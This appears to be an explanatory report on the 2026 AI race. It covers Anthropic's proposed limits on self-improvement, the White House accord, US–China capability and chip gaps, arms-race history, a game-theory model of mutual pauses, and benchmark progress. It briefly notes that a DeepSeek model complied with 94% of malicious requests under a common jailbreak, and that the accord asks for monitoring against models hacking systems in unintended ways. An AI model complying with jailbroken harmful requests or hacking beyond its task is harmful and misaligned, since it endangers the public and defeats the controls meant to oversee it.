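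Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But the state requires banks to accept those supervisors and can fine the banks, while an evaluator whom Anthropic invites in has no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he writes, so an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. But well-paid evaluators would depend on the industry's own funders. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

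This objection is a strong argument against using evaluators as a substitute for regulation, but a weaker one against having them at all, because even an evaluator without power may notice something the company would not have disclosed. Amodei's essay also called on governments to impose the same requirement on other developers, so he wasn't asking the public to rely on invitations forever.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

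Sacks's dare applies to each company separately. A joint slowdown raises a problem under antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers would get worse products than they would have if the companies had competed, which is the harm the law is meant to prevent.

Such an agreement might violate antitrust law even if it were well intentioned. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you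 can form a cartel."

Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own or in response to a rival slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain each other in roughly this way, without a contract. The legal risk arises when rivals meet to agree on a common speed and a way to catch cheats. That meeting may be necessary, since each company needs to know what the others mean by "slow" and whether they are doing it. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid this risk, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

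So Sacks was right that nobody needed permission to start. But a company that asks for government help isn't necessarily bluffing, because the help is for something it can't safely arrange with its rivals alone.

### The White House accord

Trump brought the companies together on September 29. Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document of which one page was signatures. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI in general. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.)

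The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should make sure that models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
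2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

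The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, although an auditor who examines a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. None of the four layers includes the limits he proposed on the rate of progress, so a company could comply fully and still double its speed. In Gan's model of the accord, audits make the race safer without slowing it down.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products, including a personal assistant, meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

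### Five principles for a law

Amodei published his second essay on November 30. By then Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress from January, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), so a federal law looked less remote. Amodei proposed building it on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
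2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them, which would answer part of Karpf's objection.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After developing a significantly more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
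5. **Pacing the frontier.** More capable models must come with matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could also block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

AI companies have used models for years to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently. Amodei wants to stop a runaway loop without banning that work, but there is no natural boundary between the two. The waiting period tries to create one by interrupting the loop after every generation, which gives people time to study the new model. The company can continue its research with the old model during the wait.

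Amodei's other requests are some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company mainly seeking protection through regulation would probably want a federal law to override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Expensive rules could still favour large companies.

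### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic also partly took up Sacks's dare. Besides the 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research and the postponement of pretraining from November to January, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. This delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

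The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the median results:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

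Both rows assume developers keep applying the wait as AI improves. The first also assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The numbers are highly uncertain, but they show that a short wait can add up when applied to one model after another.

The six-week delay to pretraining has less effect, although it looked more impressive. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research during those weeks, so it can start the postponed training run with better methods than it would have had in November. The delay may still be worthwhile for security, because no one can steal the model before it exists.

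Critics who want a much larger slowdown were unimpressed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

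Lifland supports the waiting period and wants a longer one. He disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks another year or two would help greatly and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. American companies could do much of the necessary slowdown within their lead if Amodei is right about alignment, but if Lifland is right, even full compliance with all five principles would provide too little time.

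### The race to the top

Many of Anthropic's critics ask why a company so worried about the race stays in it. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", which he explained at more length in the second essay. He uses the term for a careful company's influence on the rest of the industry, not for hurrying to build safe AI before somebody builds the unsafe kind. Such a company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. Competition for staff also pushes rivals to copy its practices.

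He admits a "real tension" in the strategy, because the leading company has the most influence but also speeds up everyone else. A better Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to move faster, whatever safety report comes with it. The strategy therefore reduces danger only if the benefit of the precautions that rivals copy outweighs the harm of everyone having less time.

Amodei believes that Anthropic's record passes this test. He says it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But the test requires a comparison with a world in which Anthropic never existed, or was content to stay a little behind, and nobody can observe that world. Coxon, who also worked at Anthropic, reached the opposite conclusion from Amodei.

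Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and Mowshowitz presses him on this. The concession weakens the case for pushing the frontier, because a close second could publish the same research and recruit many of the same people while giving its rivals less reason to hurry. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and if so, rivals who copied all of them would still not be safe. The race-to-the-top argument is strongest for problems that existing methods can solve, such as blocking help with biological weapons, where copying a good filter makes each company's product safer. It is much weaker for a problem that Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan to solve.

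### Whether anyone slowed down

Nothing the companies signed or announced between July and November legally required any of them to slow down. The letter asked for tools, the accord relied on moral obligation, and the five principles were proposals to Congress. Anthropic can also abandon its own measures, though doing so would embarrass it.

Release dates show no industry-wide slowdown after September 12. OpenAI and Google both released stronger models in November. Releases are an imperfect measure, since a company might finish old projects while starting fewer new ones, and outsiders would not see the difference for months. OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face incident may have delayed its work somewhat, but it decided to pause before the September agreement.

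Anthropic's delay is the clearest, but it came while AI development was speeding up. METR reported in November that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. On November 29, the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit how fast AI can improve itself, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in Gemini.

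## The United States, China and the comparison with past arms races

Even if every American developer slowed down, Chinese developers could carry on. Vice President Vance has warned that if America pauses to work on safety, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites this remark as an example of how American leaders use China to argue against regulation.

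Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a fuller case for staying ahead. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies by 2028, and thinks the countries that lead will set the rules for it. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could remove that need. Anthropic says China has the talent, energy and data to compete but too few advanced chips. It believes Chinese companies stay close only by getting American chips despite export controls and by copying American models.

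Anthropic describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes both routes, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does nothing, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

Anthropic accepts much of the race argument. It warns that in a close race, companies on both sides would release models without prudent safety measures and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It argues that a long lead would give the leader time to be careful. It also gives reasons to worry about the Chinese developers who are behind. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American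 models.

None of Anthropic's recommendations would slow an American company, and the Chinese companies it wants to restrict are its competitors. Its factual claims therefore need support from independent sources.

### The gap in months and in chips

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A US government evaluation in April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, put that model about eight months behind.

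In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests for building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". A week later, British and American government testers reported that it was well behind the top American models in hacking (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

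Later estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models varied just as widely. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Both could be right, because a few points on a test that every leading model nearly passes may represent many months of work.

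A lead of about seven months is enough for some kinds of slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of it. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research would use up all of it if American progress stopped and Chinese progress continued at the same speed.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite photographs of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's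 largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Inner Mongolia site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

Comparing the two countries' largest data centers could mislead, but chip production also suggests that the United States is ahead. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

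Chinese companies also use chips outside China. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing power at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity, so estimates based only on Chinese-made chips greatly understate the computing power Chinese developers can use.

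The United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip under certain conditions. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. A government would be unlikely to permit such sales if it believed that a lead of a few months would determine the balance of power for the century.

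### Copying the leader

*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may partly explain why Chinese developers are only months behind US developers despite having much less computing power. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology.

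These numbers show that copying was widespread, but they don't measure how much it helped. Kimi K3's uneven results fit the accusation, since a company that copied would do best on the tasks it had copied, but concentrating on coding could also explain them.

Followers can learn from a leader without copying its outputs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up may also speed up a competitor instead of widening its lead.

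This is a problem for the argument that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. The more Chinese developers depend on American models, the less progress they could make if American companies stopped producing better ones. They might catch up, but to go further they would have to make the next discoveries themselves, with less computing power. Anthropic can't easily argue both that Chinese progress depends on copying and that it would continue unchanged with nothing new to copy.

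A slowdown in America would probably slow China too, at least at first, so America would lose less of its lead than a simple count of months suggests. But Anthropic also says that China has world-class researchers, and a follower that caught up might no longer need to copy.

### What China says it wants

Some Chinese executives describe their companies' goals much as their American counterparts do. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

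The Chinese government's public priorities are different. Even Anthropic describes the government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, as an effort to get AI into the economy and the state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

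American officials have been more explicit. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The evidence that the Chinese government wants to be strong in AI is much better than the evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence. Public statements can't rule out a secret programme, though, and Wu's roadmap shows that at least one large company wants to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade the government to start racing.

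### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of extremely powerful bomb might be possible. The letter also noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only eight months earlier, so the fear that Germany would build the bomb first was reasonable. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic weapons, because of that fear.

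By 1942, though, German officials had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Germany kept a small research programme, but its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany gave up on building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany had stopped, apparently the only scientist to resign for that reason. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan.

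The Soviet Union did catch up, partly by copying. Spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the design, and in August 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb closely based on it. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date, so the United States underestimated the Soviet Union within a decade of overestimating another rival.

Early attempts at restraint failed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union distrusted the terms and was already working on its own bomb. The two countries did not agree to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground until 1963, by which time both had large arsenals and had come close to war over Cuba.

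### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from spy flights, but he didn't want to reveal what the flights had found.

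The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 after studying photographs from new spy satellites. The real number was probably about four. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had consistently given some of the highest estimates. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from technology companies.

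The United States' mistaken belief that it was in a missile race with the Soviet Union helped to start a real one. Even after learning that the Soviets were behind, the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets built more of their own until they had caught up.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers and sharply limited defences against missiles, and each used satellites to check on the other. The United States also shared information with the Soviets about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither country wanted the other to have an accident. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share solutions to AI alignment for the same reason.

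American estimates of China's AI are probably better than the estimates of Soviet missiles were in 1958, since anyone can test the models China has released. China's unreleased models and its government's intentions are much harder to judge. Verifying an agreement would also be harder than it was in 1972. Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling towers, as Cottier and Bye found at Horinger, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

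### Whether being first would settle anything

Arbel and Tokson object that an AI race has no finish line. They argue that military technology spreads, and AI spreads faster than most, so a country could secure a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and prefers to call the competition an ongoing contest for advantage.

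The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese companies to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. Wang therefore doubts that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, unless it were decisive immediately. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, adds that getting the atomic bomb first mattered greatly during the Second World War, when the countries building it were already fighting for survival, but that coming second mattered much less in the Cold War.

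Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, because both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI research leaks more easily, but it depends on advanced chips.

Supporters of racing reply that AI could improve itself so quickly that even a short lead would be decisive. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic also expects an advantage in computing power to compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods.

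Arbel and Tokson answer that such a lead would last only if the gains from self-improvement kept growing exponentially, whereas most technologies bring diminishing returns. They also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and rivals to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. But a rival that started self-improvement later, with a tenth of the chips, might never catch up. Even if it could, the leader might act first.

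The leader would still need to turn better AI into power over a nuclear-armed state, perhaps by finding the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that a cyberattack could reach.

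History also suggests that an advantage is not decisive unless a government is willing to use it. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, but it had few bombs at first, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would require very fast progress, a rival unable to steal or copy the technology in time, a way to overcome that rival's nuclear deterrent, and leaders willing to use the advantage. Each of these is possible, but all four together are much less certain than talk of winning the race implies.

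### When two states would both rather stop

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it self-defeating. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If they hold, a government about to lose would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres, or even start a war, before the rival finished. The fear of losing would push both sides to skip the work needed to keep control of the AI. A government that won would also have overwhelming power over its own citizens, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

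"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather stop if the other stops and races only for fear that the other won't.

The weak point is the assumption that governments understand the stakes. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such a dismissal would make a preventive attack less likely but would also remove much of the reason for restraint.

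Roussel and colleagues calculate when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to build superintelligence first, but if a racing state is first, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states. A state that pauses can still be first, but it takes longer, and its superintelligence carries no risk of catastrophe.

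Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, so it is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth minus C. If its rival pauses, a state also does best to pause when

C ≥ (winner's advantage ÷ risk) × (1 − e^(−risk ÷ uncertainty)) × rival's chance of winning − 1.

The rival's chance here is its chance if both pause. *Uncertainty* measures how much luck affects who wins, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

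For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with the risk at 0.15 and uncertainty at 0.1, the formula gives C = 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. A state with that value of C would accept a gamble between winning and catastrophe over a safe defeat only if its chance of winning were at least 61%. Any more cautious state would want to pause if its rival did.

If C is 3, the state's expected payoffs are:

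| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| State races | 0.327 | −0.025 |

Each state should do whatever its rival does, and both are much better off if both pause. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. C must be above about 8.9 for a state to be better off pausing even if its rival races, and both states race when C is below 1.59.

Restraint is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower cut-off drops from 1.59 to about 0.8. Doubts about the danger make restraint harder. With a risk of 5% instead of 15%, the cut-off rises to about 2.9, even though racing then adds less speed.

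The effect of a lead counts against Anthropic's claim that the prospects for working with China on safety are best when America is far ahead. Suppose America's lead gives it a 73% chance of winning if both countries pause. America then prefers a joint pause once C reaches about 0.4, but China doesn't prefer one until C reaches about 2.8, because the weaker side gains more from a gamble. A large lead might still give America bargaining power, which the model leaves out.

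The model also makes restraint look easier than it would be by assuming that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe and by leaving out the possibility that a state promises to pause and then races in secret. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The result also depends on how much governments fear a catastrophe, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later said that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

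## Tests of how close AI is to human-level ability

How much to worry about a race to superintelligence depends on how far away superintelligence is. No test measures this directly, so people infer it from tests of narrower abilities.

A model that answers 98% of a set of physics questions correctly may still be less capable than a physicist, for three reasons. First, a test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a physicist may have to find out which measurements to trust. Second, a physicist's job involves more than completing separate tasks. It includes deciding what is worth calculating, noticing when a project has gone wrong, and getting better at all this over the years. Third, a high average score doesn't guarantee reliability over a long project. Unless someone catches its mistakes, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get every step of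 a 50-step project right only 36% of the time (0.98 to the 50th power).

A claim about human-level AI has to cross these gaps for nearly every kind of cognitive work.

### New mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had Claude start in an easier area of mathematics, then moved the work to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

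The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, with no paper to explain it. Nobody could read that much code, so trust in the proof depends on how people checked it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, so nobody bent the wording to fit the proof.
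2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it. For two of these programs, there is also a mathematical guarantee that they will never pass a false proof, as long as set theory itself is sound.

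The checking programs worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with the checks. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The proof is real mathematical work, not a test meant to approximate it. But Alpöge chose the problem and guided the search, and one success can't show how often such attempts fail.

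Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI released the manuscripts on October 6 and withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

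A score of 9% means more here than it would on a school exam, because the model tried thousands of research problems with little help. The figure combines full solutions with partial progress, so the model fully solved less than 9%. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest.

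A model that is strong in mathematics may be weaker in other fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, with separate versions for particular fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Physics problems and unfamiliar games

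*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics research, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several correct answers were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

With only 50 problems, the model's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. A more important limit is that every problem was well defined. A large part of a physicist's work is turning a vague question into a calculation with one answer, and somebody had already done that for these problems.

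ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to two posts by Mowshowitz. A setup is the software around a model, which can give it instructions, tools and somewhere to keep notes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

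Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, but this doesn't show how close AI is to human ability, because nobody knows how much ability each point represents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about benchmarks in general, arguing that a small rise in a score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Solving the remaining fifth of ARC-AGI-3 might require only a minor fix, or it might require something that current models lack.

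### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gets round arbitrary points by measuring tasks in human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, with extra pay for speed or success. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. (These details are in a review on the blog emptysqua.re.)
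2. AI models attempt the same tasks, with no time limit.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope).

A model succeeds 50% of the time on tasks exactly as long as its horizon. The slope determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 1 succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks.

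A model with a 40-hour horizon may finish a 40-hour task much sooner, and the horizon doesn't cover every task of that length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the results to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, though the results come from software engineering tasks.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth per year, compared with a little over threefold in the 2025 paper, which found a doubling every seven months.

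### Working out a doubling time

Anyone can roughly check METR's figure with two models and the formula

doubling time = months between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, released 18.3 months later, had a horizon of roughly 40 hours if "a work week" is taken literally. That is a 48-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. METR's estimate of the doubling time is slightly longer, but it is based on many more models, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

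The 40 hours could easily be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Suppose only the later estimate were off by that much:

| GPT-6 Astra's horizon | Doublings since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling time |
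|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 4.4 | 4.2 months |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 3.3 months |
| 92 hours | 6.8 | 2.7 months |

Growth would still be fast even if the horizon estimate were far off. ErnestScribbler likewise found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias has not been tested. If so, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth could be even faster.

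Doubling times calculated over a short interval, however, are too uncertain to be of much use. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, which implies a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which gives doubling times ranging from two and a half years to about three weeks.

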